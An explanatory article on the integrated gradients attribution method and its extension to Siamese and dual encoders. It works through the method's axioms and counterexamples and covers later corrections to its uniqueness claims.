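# Integrated gradients and its extension to models that compare two inputs

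## Feature attribution and models that compare two inputs

Integrated gradients explains a single output of a neural network by dividing it among the parts of the input. For example, it can divide the score that a network gives to the label "dog" for a photograph among the photograph's pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) for networks that take one input. Many networks take two inputs, such as a search query and a document or a caption and a photograph, and return a number for how well the two match. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó extended the principle to these networks in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023). Their version assigns credit to pairs of parts, one from each input.

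### Networks, gradients and attribution

A neural network is a function that, in the simplest case, maps a list of real numbers to a single real number (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*). The output also depends on a second set of numbers, the parameters, which training adjusts. For a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, the input is a list of 30,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. These numbers, or natural groups of them such as the three values of one pixel, are the features of the input. The network computes its output in stages called layers, each a fairly simple function of the one before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

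The gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. It has one entry per feature, a partial derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the entry for a pixel value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Krishna and Kamath (2026) show the most direct use of the gradient in a university lecture on interpretability. They take the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to every pixel, drop the signs, and keep the largest of each pixel's three colour values. The resulting map shows the pixels to which the score is most sensitive.

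Sensitivity is a rate, but explaining an output usually requires amounts. An attribution is a number assigned to a feature as its share of the output. In a linear model, each feature's share is its coefficient times its value. For example, if F = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, the output is 14, of which the first feature contributes 12 and the second contributes 2. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that practitioners routinely inspect these products to debug linear models, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network. But a deep network's gradient varies with the input, so its value at a single point can be misleading. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input to the actual one.

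Attributions have practical uses. One of the networks in the 2017 paper grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and a doctor who can see which spots produced the grade can better judge whether to trust or overrule it. Another network sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, and attributions exposed a fault in it by showing that the name "Charles" pushed the network toward the yes-or-no category.

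The shares in the linear example above depend on the input chosen for comparison. The shares 12 and 2 account for the difference between the output at (4, 1) and the output at (0, 0). If (4, 1) is compared with (3, 1) instead, the difference is only 3, and all of it belongs to the first feature because the second has not changed. Both divisions are correct, but for different comparisons. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to the way people assign blame, which always involves a comparison with the case where the cause is absent. For example, someone who blames a missed bus for arriving late is comparing that day with one on which they caught the bus.

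A network has no setting for "this feature is absent", so the analyst must choose a neutral reference input to compare with the actual one. Papers on integrated gradients call this the baseline. For images, it is usually a black image. For text, the 2017 paper replaces the words with vectors of zeros, while Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, the filler symbols that bring texts to the same length. If the network's output for the reference input is close to zero, the shares add up to roughly the output for the actual input, which makes them easier to interpret.

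### From words to vectors

Text has to become numbers before a network can process it. A program first cuts the text into tokens, the smallest units the network handles. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. Each token then receives a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. At this point the vector is the same wherever the token occurs. Halverson compares it to a dictionary entry, since "bank" has one entry that covers both rivers and money.

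A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns these fixed entries into representations of words in context. It is a stack of layers that each work in two steps. The first step, called self-attention, updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens' vectors. The network computes the weights from the vectors, so in a sentence about a walk along a river, the vector for "bank" can draw heavily on the vector for "river". In the second step, a small network processes each vector separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, uses the same small network at every position within a layer but different parameters in each layer.

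Every layer has the same number of positions, so a vector deep in the network still corresponds to a particular token, although it also contains much information from the surrounding tokens. Möller and colleagues use this correspondence to attribute scores to the vectors at a hidden layer, as well as to the raw input, and still label the results with words.

Comparing whole texts requires a single vector for each text. An encoder is a network that turns each input into a vector of fixed length, called the input's embedding. (The literature also uses "embedding" for the starting vectors of individual tokens.) A sentence encoder often computes the embedding by averaging the token vectors of the last layer. The individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything a person could name, but embeddings are useful for comparison because training places inputs with similar meanings close together.

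The dot product is the basic tool for comparing two vectors. It multiplies the numbers in each matching position and adds up the results. For (2, 1) and (3, −1), this gives 6 − 1 = 5. The dot product is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, but it also grows with the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity removes that effect by dividing the dot product by both lengths. It ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

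Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a small case with word counts from Wikipedia. They describe each word by how often it occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer":

| Word | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" | Cosine with "information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 1 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 0.996 |
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 | 0.018 |

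The counts for "information" are about twice those for "digital", but the cosine is almost 1 because the two rows have nearly the same proportions. Embeddings from a modern encoder have hundreds of numbers that no one chose by hand, but the comparison works the same way.

### Two encoders and one score

A dual encoder embeds two inputs separately and scores them by the dot product or cosine of their embeddings. When both inputs go through the same encoder, the model is called Siamese. Another design feeds both texts into one network together, so that self-attention can connect words across them. *Retrieval-based Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes this design as more accurate but impractical for searching a large collection, because the network would have to run again on every document for each new query. With a dual encoder, a search engine embeds all the documents once and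 stores the vectors. Each new query then requires one pass through the encoder and many fast dot products.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced a Siamese sentence encoder built from BERT, a transformer that scores two sentences by processing them together. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, BERT has to process almost 50 million pairs, which takes about 65 hours on one graphics processor. The Siamese encoder computes 10,000 embeddings in about 5 seconds, and computing their cosine similarities takes another 0.01 seconds.

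Encoders of this type make semantic search, or search by meaning, possible. A keyword engine finds only pages that contain the words of the query, so a person who types "leaking tap" may never see a good page on repairing faucets. In a well-trained embedding space the two phrases lie close together, so semantic search finds the page.

CLIP applies the same design to pictures and text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained one encoder for images and another for text on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. At each training step, the model received 32,768 images with their texts and had to match them. Training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of all the other combinations. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product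 and the cosine are equal. CLIP is a dual encoder but not a Siamese one, since images and text need different encoders. A common use is image retrieval, where someone types "a dog on a beach" and the system returns the stored photographs whose embeddings score highest against that phrase, even if nobody has labelled them.

### Why the credit belongs to pairs

Such a system ranks documents without explaining the ranking. A user may want to know why one document came first and another did not appear. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, add that two texts can score highly because they mean the same thing, deal with related subjects, or merely share some words, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases. They also expect that operators in sensitive fields may have to justify a result, possibly in a legal setting.

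Attribution looks like the natural remedy, but the form of the score gets in the way. Write the two inputs as a and b and the encoder as e. A Siamese model then computes

f(a, b) = e(a) · e(b).

The dot product is a sum in which each term multiplies one number from the embedding of a by the corresponding number from the embedding of b. For the earlier embeddings (2, 1) and (3, −1), the first term is 2 × 3 = 6. If we replace b with a text whose embedding is (−3, −1), the first term becomes 2 × (−3) = −6. The 2 in the embedding of a hasn't changed, but it now lowers the score instead of raising it, because its contribution depends on the number it is multiplied by.

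The same holds for words. Suppose each number in an embedding were a sum of contributions from the words of the text. If the first text had three words and the second had two, multiplying their sums would give six products, one for each pairing of a word from the first text with a word from the second. The score would then split into shares for pairs of words. In a real encoder, the words affect one another in the layers, so no such sum exists, and the 2023 paper needed a substitute for it.

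Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) extended the method to CLIP in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller is the Möller of the 2023 paper). They concluded that the predictions of dual encoders depend on interactions between features and not on individual features. This correctly describes the formula, but if one number in the embedding were nearly the same for every possible b, the term containing it would behave like a contribution from a alone. Reference inputs help here too, because comparing a and b with neutral versions of both can separate what they contribute jointly from what either would contribute when paired with a neutral input.

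One can still apply a single-input method to such a model by holding b fixed and treating the score as a function of a. This gives one number for each word of a, which is a valid answer to a narrower question, but it does not show which word of b was involved. It can also hide opposing effects, because a word that matches one part of b strongly and clashes just as strongly with another gets a share near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their conclusion, writing that their work had not addressed interactions between input features.

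Möller and colleagues illustrate attribution to pairs of words with two sentences that mention coffee. One contains the words "not" and "good", and the other contains "bad". Their model gives the two a similarity of 0.82, which is sensible, since coffee that is not good is much the same as bad coffee. A list of important words would not show whether the model had connected "not" and "good" with "bad" or had merely found "coffee" in both sentences. The attributions to pairs show that it made the connection here, because "not" and "good" receive credit together with "bad", and "coffee" in one sentence receives credit together with "coffee" in the other. The paper presents these attributions in a table called the attribution matrix, with the tokens of one sentence as rows and those of the other as columns.

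## How integrated gradients works and why it satisfies its axioms

### Where the plain gradient fails

A gradient taken only at the actual input can mislead, because the output may be flat there even when the input has had a large effect on it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one feature and one ReLU. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks that keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The network is

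F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

For x below 1, this simplifies to F(x) = x. For x above 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the output stays at 1. If the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input, the counterpart of the shares in a linear model, is also 0.

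Flat regions of this kind, known as saturation, also occur in large trained networks. In an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), the same team scaled photographs from black up to full brightness and recorded the activity inside the image classifier Inception. From 60% of full brightness onward, the activity in the deepest layer they examined pointed in almost the same direction as at full brightness, with a cosine distance below 0.01.

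They also found saturation in a language model. After the words "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The gradient scores of the four preceding words were all between −0.0021 and 0.0054, and "more", the obvious cue for "than", had a slightly negative score.

### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated gradients also takes in the gradients on the way from the reference input to the actual one. Call the reference input r and the actual input x. The points on the straight line between them are r + α(x − r), where α runs from 0 to 1. If r is a black image, these points are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. The attribution to feature i is

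IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα.

Because α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of the feature's partial derivative along the line. The factor xᵢ − rᵢ is the change in the feature, and multiplying by it turns the average rate into an amount, just as multiplying average speed by time gives a distance. If the feature decreased and this raised the output, both the average derivative and xᵢ − rᵢ are negative, so the attribution is positive.

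In the ReLU example, the point on the line is 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so its average is ½. The attribution is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

In the language-model example, with zero vectors as the reference input, integrated gradients assigns 0.6609 to "more", 0.1890 to "claimed", −0.1363 to "shareholders" and −0.1814 to "the". These add up to 0.5322, close to the predicted probability of 0.5307. A small gap is normal because software approximates the integral with a finite sum and the output for the reference input may not be exactly zero.

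A case with two features shows how the method divides credit. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁² + 2x₁x₂,

with reference input (0, 0) and actual input (1, 2). The output rises from 0 to 8. The partial derivatives are 8x₁ + 2x₂ for x₁ and 2x₁ for x₂. The points on the line are (α, 2α), where these derivatives equal 12α and 2α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, so the averages are 6 and 1. Multiplying by the distances 1 and 2 gives

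IG₁ = 1 × 6 = 6 and IG₂ = 2 × 1 = 2.

The two attributions add up to 8, the actual change. Gradient times input uses only the derivatives at the end of the line, 12 and 2, and gives attributions of 12 and 4. These add up to 16, twice the actual change, because the method applies the steepest slope on the line to the whole line.

The formula was in use before it was applied to networks. Economists call it Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, after Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book, and use it to divide the cost of a joint project among the participants. In that setting, F gives the cost as a function of each participant's demand, and the reference input is zero demand. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write out the economic formula in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, and show that it is identical to the formula for integrated gradients.

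### Why the case for the method rests on axioms

In this field, an axiom is a property that any attribution method ought to have, whatever network it explains. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that settled which method was right. One common test removes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls. But the altered images look unnatural, and the score may fall only because the network was not trained on images like them.

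Another test measures the fraction of the attribution that lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. On 82 of 100 photographs in the 2016 paper, integrated gradients placed a larger fraction inside the box than plain gradients did. However, a network may have good reason to use the surroundings. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf, which the box test counts as an error even if the network relied on the leaf. A poor result can therefore come from either the attribution method or the network, and the test does not distinguish between them.

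Axioms avoid this problem because we can prove or disprove that a method satisfies them without running any network. Checking a method against them can show that it gives indefensible answers in simple cases, but it cannot show that an explanation is useful to its reader.

### Completeness

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output:

IG₁(x) + IG₂(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(r).

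Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the same property is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency".

Completeness matters most when people use the output as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data, where the shares ought to account for the whole premium. Completeness also gives each attribution a unit and a sign. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) explains that the size is how much of the change in the output the feature contributed, and the sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output. Because completeness gives the attributions a known total, the 2017 paper can report them as percentages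 of the score for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms account for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%.

To prove completeness, follow the output along the line and write it as a function of α alone:

g(α) = F(r + α(x − r)).

As α grows, every feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − rᵢ. By the chain rule, the output therefore changes at the rate

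g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns each term on the right into the attribution to one feature. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is F(x) − F(r). In the two-feature example, g(α) = 4α² + 2α × 2α = 8α², so g′(α) = 16α. Of this, 12α comes from x₁ and 4α from x₂, and integrating these gives attributions of 6 and 2.

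The general form of this argument is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, which also holds for curved paths. Every path method is therefore complete. (A path method integrates gradients along some chosen path from the reference input to the actual one, and integrated gradients is the path method that uses the straight line.)

Completeness fixes only the total. A method that always gave the entire change to x₁ would satisfy it too.

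### Sensitivity

Sundararajan and colleagues define sensitivity in two parts. Sensitivity(a) says that if an input differs from the reference input in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. This is a weak requirement, since nothing else could have caused the difference in output, but gradient times input fails it in the one-ReLU example.

Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity(a) because it satisfies completeness. Every unchanged feature has xⱼ − rⱼ = 0 and so receives zero, which means the one feature that changed must receive the whole nonzero difference in output. For example, if F = x₁x₂ and the input changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the attributions are (0, 1).

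The 2017 paper gives a shorter argument, claiming that completeness by itself implies sensitivity(a). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) corrects this. The implication holds for integrated gradients and other path methods whose path is monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction along it, but not for attribution methods in general. For example, a method that attributes the whole change in output to x₁ is complete, but it gives x₂ nothing even when only x₂ has changed.

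Even a path method can fail if its path doubles back. Take the function F = x₁(1 − x₂), the reference input (0, 0) and the actual input (1, 0), so that only x₁ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1. Instead of the straight line, use a detour that Lundstrom and colleagues employ in a related counterexample:

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x₂ rises while x₁ is 0. The output stays at 0, so x₂ earns nothing.
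- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is 1. The output still stays at 0, so x₁ earns nothing.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls back while x₁ is 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, and x₂ earns 1.

The attributions are (0, 1). They add up correctly, but all the credit goes to the feature that has the same value in both inputs. A monotone path rules this out, because a feature that starts and ends at the same value without reversing direction must stay constant.

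In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey repeat the original claim that completeness alone implies sensitivity(a), although elsewhere they list the other axiom needed, which they call "missingness". Missingness gives zero attribution to every feature whose value is the same in both inputs, and together with completeness it implies sensitivity(a).

Two earlier methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, fail sensitivity(a) because of the way they treat negative signals. Both work backwards from the output to the features, much as the computation of a gradient does, but they discard any negative signal that arrives at a ReLU. The appendix of the 2017 paper tests them on the network

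G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

Suppose x₁ stays at 3 while x₂ rises from 0 to 1, which lowers the output from 2 to 1. Because x₂ enters with a minus sign, the signal sent back to ReLU(x₂) is negative. Both methods drop it there and give x₂ an attribution of zero, while integrated gradients gives the correct −1. The same failure affects any feature that acts only by lowering the output through such a unit, so it could hide evidence against a prediction.

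Sensitivity(b), which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call dummy, requires that a feature receive zero attribution if the output never depends on it, whatever values the other features take. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because the partial derivative for such a feature is zero everywhere, so its average along the path is zero, and so is the attribution. Unlike missingness, this axiom covers features that have changed. For example, a pixel that goes from black to white must still receive zero if the network ignores it.

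### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution assigns credit for the output to the input, a definition that doesn't involve the network's internal structure. They also point out that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs can produce different parameters for the same function. If the attributions also differed, the difference would come from the training run and not from the function.

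Integrated gradients is invariant because its formula contains only the inputs and the partial derivatives of F. The derivatives measure how the output varies with the input, which is the same for both networks. Software computes them layer by layer, but the chain rule guarantees that the result does not depend on the intermediate steps.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lack this guarantee. Both were designed to handle regions where the function is flat by using finite steps instead of gradients. DeepLIFT runs the network on the reference input and the actual input, and measures how much each internal unit changes between them. LRP starts with the output score and moves back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. Ancona and colleagues showed that standard versions of both methods amount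 to the chain rule with an average slope in place of the derivative at each nonlinear unit. For DeepLIFT, this slope is the unit's change in output divided by its change in input.

The chain rule does not hold in general for average slopes. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a formula for a single chain of quantities, but there the intermediate difference cancels and the rule does hold. The trouble starts when several features meet in one unit. The appendix of the paper has a proper counterexample, which compares G with the network

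H(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

G and H are the same function, although G subtracts 1 after the ReLU on x₁ and H subtracts it before. When x₁ is at least 1, the two formulas are identical. When x₁ is below 1, the quantity inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both give 0.

Between the reference input (0, 0) and the actual input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line connecting them, the output and its gradient are 0 for the first half, and the gradient is (1, −1) for the second half. The average gradient is therefore (½, −½), and multiplying it by the distances 3 and 1 gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

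DeepLIFT gives G and H different attributions because the flat stretch shrinks both features' contributions in G but only x₁'s in H. In G, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, with x₁ contributing 3 and x₂ contributing −1. The outer ReLU turns this rise of 2 into a rise of 1, so its average slope is ½, and both contributions shrink by half to 1.5 and −0.5. In H, the inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by only 2, so x₁ contributes 2 instead of 3. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1 and the contributions remain 2 and −1.

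| Method | Attributions in G | Attributions in H |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, as in the 2017 paper | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The LRP figures depend on the method ignoring constants, such as the −1 in each network, when it divides a unit's amount. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP, a common version that includes the constants, equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. This version gives (3, −1) for both networks, so the counterexample does not apply to it. But it violates completeness, because the attributions sum to 3 − 1 = 2 and the output rose by only 1.

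Later work found failures that do not depend on this detail. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, a version of LRP made for transformers, whose self-attention multiplies signals together. At each multiplication, AttnLRP splits the attribution equally between the factors, so the result depends on the order of multiplication. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the attributions are (6, 6, 12), and if it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, they are (12, 6, 6). Integrated gradients with a reference input of zeros gives 8 to each feature in either case. In the paper's experiment with a small attention model trained on images of handwritten digits, the LRP attributions also changed with the order of multiplication.

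*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates the problem in VGG19, a large image classifier. In the experiment, parts of the image had no connection to the output under study. The researchers then added neurons whose effects cancel, so the function stayed the same. One LRP rule, z⁺, counts only positive contributions, so it does not account for the cancellation. After the change, it assigned nearly all the attribution to the disconnected parts, which also violates sensitivity(b).

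Invariance may not always be desirable. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) accepts the axiom as a sensible aim for explaining a function, but points out that rule-based methods treat a prediction as messages passing through a network, and their results depend on the network's structure by design. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output may want that dependence. The VGG19 result is still hard to defend, because it credits pixels that have no influence.

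DeepLIFT can also be a reasonable substitute for integrated gradients, and it needs far less computation. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave similar results, especially on simple models. DeepLIFT was a poor approximation on recurrent networks that multiply signals, where it also lost completeness.

### Linearity

Suppose a model is a weighted sum of two others, aF₁ + bF₂. Linearity requires its attributions to be the same weighted sum of the attributions for F₁ and F₂. For example, if an ensemble averages the outputs of two models, a pixel's attribution in the ensemble should be the average of its attributions in the two models. Integrated gradients satisfies linearity because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, and the same is true of averages.

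Linearity lets us check the two-feature example term by term. At the input (1, 2), the term 4x₁² contributes 4 to the output. It does not involve x₂, so by sensitivity(b) and completeness all 4 go to x₁. The term 2x₁x₂ also contributes 4. Its derivatives along the line are 4α and 2α, which give attributions of 2 and 2. Adding (4, 0) and (2, 2) gives (6, 2) again.

The even split of the second term follows a general rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that when the reference input is zero, integrated gradients divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents. In x₁x₂ both exponents are 1, so each feature receives half the product, whatever its value. In x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, x₁ receives 100/101 of the product. They consider this fairer than an even split, since x₁ is multiplied in 100 times and x₂ only once.

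Linearity also applies to a dual encoder's score e(a) · e(b) when b is fixed. One can separately attribute each number in e(a) to the features of a, then add the results, weighted by the numbers in e(b).

### Symmetry preservation

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. For example, x₁ and x₂ are symmetric in any function of their sum. Symmetry preservation requires that two such features receive equal attributions whenever their values are equal in the actual input and also equal in the reference input, because they then play identical roles.

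If two symmetric features have the same baseline value and the same input value, integrated gradients gives them equal attributions because its path is a straight line. The two features are equal at every point on that line. Wherever they are equal, the symmetry of F makes their partial derivatives equal too, because raising either one by a small amount has the same effect. Each feature's attribution is its average partial derivative along the line times its distance from baseline to input, and both quantities are the same for the two features.

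Other paths can violate symmetry. For F = x₁x₂, with reference input (0, 0) and actual input (1, 1), the straight line gives ½ to each feature. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ increases. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that symmetry singles out the straight line among all paths, but later work had to correct this claim.

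Because of the condition on the values, this axiom does not constrain the attributions in the earlier example. The function 2x₁x₂ is symmetric, but the two values in the input (1, 2) differ. The attributions are equal because of the form of the product.

### When the integral exists

All these proofs assume that the partial derivatives exist along the line, except at isolated points, which do not affect the average. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. In the one-ReLU example, the line crosses such a point at x = 1, and the average is still ½.

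Sundararajan and colleagues require the function to be continuous over the whole input space and its partial derivatives to be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, meaning one that takes up no volume. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations meet this condition. But a line also takes up no volume, so the condition allows the partial derivatives to be discontinuous at every point on a line.

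Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple case, F = max(x₁, x₂), with reference input (0, 0) and actual input (1, 1). F is not differentiable where x₁ = x₂. These points form a diagonal line with no area, so F meets the 2017 condition. But the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along that line. At any point (t, t) on it, raising x₁ increases F at a rate of 1, while lowering x₁ leaves F at t, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ does not exist. The same is true of x₂. Integrated gradients averages these derivatives along the path, so it is undefined here. The correct condition is that the partial derivatives exist at almost every point of the path itself.

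Inputs close to the diagonal do have attributions, but a tiny change in the input can move all the credit from one feature to the other. For (1.01, 1), the maximum equals x₁ all along the line, so x₁ receives all the credit, while for (1, 1.01) x₂ does.

Software usually returns numbers even on the diagonal, because it assigns some slope to a ReLU at zero. If that slope is 0, the result is (0, 1) for a network that computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, but (1, 0) for one that computes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Implementation invariance fails here because its proof relies on derivatives that do not exist on the diagonal.

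Replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve, removes the problem. Both versions of the maximum then give (½, ½), however closely softplus follows the ReLU. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that when almost every point of the line avoids the kinks, the attributions for the smoothed network approach those for the original as softplus approaches the ReLU. Ordinary ReLU networks therefore cause no problem as long as the line crosses the kinks without running along them.

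## Whether the axioms determine a unique method

### Path methods

Integrated gradients moves all the features from the reference input to the actual input together, each at a constant rate. Other path methods can move them in a different order or at varying speeds. Write γ(t) for the point that the path has reached at time t, with γ(0) = r and γ(1) = x. The attribution to feature i is

Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt,

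where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is changing. A feature earns credit only while it moves, and the amount depends on where the other features are at that moment.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show how to read the attributions for F = x₁x₂ off a graph of the path from the reference input (0, 0) to the actual input (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the attribution to x₁ is the area under the path, because the derivative of F with respect to x₁ is x₂. The attribution to x₂ is the area above the path within the unit square.

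The straight line cuts the square in half, which gives (½, ½) as before. The path through the corner (1, 0) has no area under it, so it gives (0, 1). The path through (0, 1) has the whole square under it and gives (1, 0). Curves between these two paths can produce any other split.

Attributions computed along any of these paths satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance, for the same reasons as those computed along the straight line. Choosing the straight line therefore requires a further argument.

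### The 2017 argument and its origin in cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed first that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and second that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. If both claims held, anyone who accepted these five axioms would have to accept integrated gradients.

The claim about path methods comes from economics. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book studied games with so many players that no single player matters. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts how Billera, Heath and Raanan later turned the theory into a way to price goods with a joint production cost. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. A method is additive if, whenever the total cost is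 the sum of two costs, each participant's share is the sum of their shares in the two. This is a weaker form of linearity. A working paper by Friedman states more fully that every additive method that satisfies sensitivity(b) is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) gave no separate proof for neural networks. It argued that attribution with the reference input fixed at zero is mathematically the same problem as cost sharing. It also left out averages of path methods. If two path methods satisfy the four axioms, so does their average, which usually isn't the method for any single path. The axioms could therefore at most narrow the choice to averages of path methods.

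### Paths that double back

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that even this weaker claim is false for neural networks. Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost never falls when a participant demands more, and that no participant's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, and completeness then requires some attributions to be negative.

Allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back. One example is the detour that violated sensitivity(a) earlier, from (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). For F = x₁x₂, the output is 0 at both ends, but x₁ receives 1 between (0, 1) and (1, 1), and x₂ receives −1 between (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the attributions are (1, −1).

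A monotone path must keep x₂ at 0 throughout, so it gives (0, 0), as does any average of monotone paths. The detour is therefore not an average of monotone path methods, yet it satisfies all four axioms.

Another example in the paper shows how little the four axioms rule out. A path starting at (0, 0) runs clockwise around the edge of the unit square several times and then goes straight to (1, 1). For F = x₁x₂, each lap adds 1 to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂. With ten laps, the attributions are (10.5, −9.5), which still add up to 1.

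Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if no feature ever lowers the output when moved from its reference value toward its actual value, then no feature can receive a negative attribution. This rules out the −1 in the first example. They proved that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages of monotone path methods.

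The proof adds a linear function steep enough that its sum with the network's function never decreases, like a cost function. It then applies Friedman's theorem to the sum and uses linearity to subtract the linear part. This works for functions with continuous gradients, and the result extends to networks with ReLUs and maximums as long as the paths do not run along the kinks.

The paper left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path methods, including those whose paths double back. Conductance, a method that attributes the output to hidden units, can use such paths. When the input moves along a straight line, the vectors at a hidden layer generally follow a curve, and a unit's activity may rise and then fall. Conductance integrates along that curve.

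### Why symmetry does not force a straight line

The 2017 proof about symmetry considers a path on which x₁ exceeds x₂ for some stretch, although the two features are equal at the start and end. It then constructs a symmetric function that equals a product of the two features on that stretch and is constant elsewhere. The derivative for each feature grows with the value of the other, so x₂, the smaller feature, receives the larger attribution. This violates symmetry, so the two features must stay equal along the whole path.

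The uniqueness proof works for two features that have equal values in the reference input and equal values in the actual input, but the symmetry axiom doesn't apply to any other features. Lerma and Lucas therefore built a path that is straight when two features meet this condition and bends otherwise. Integrating along this path preserves symmetry, but the resulting method is not integrated gradients.

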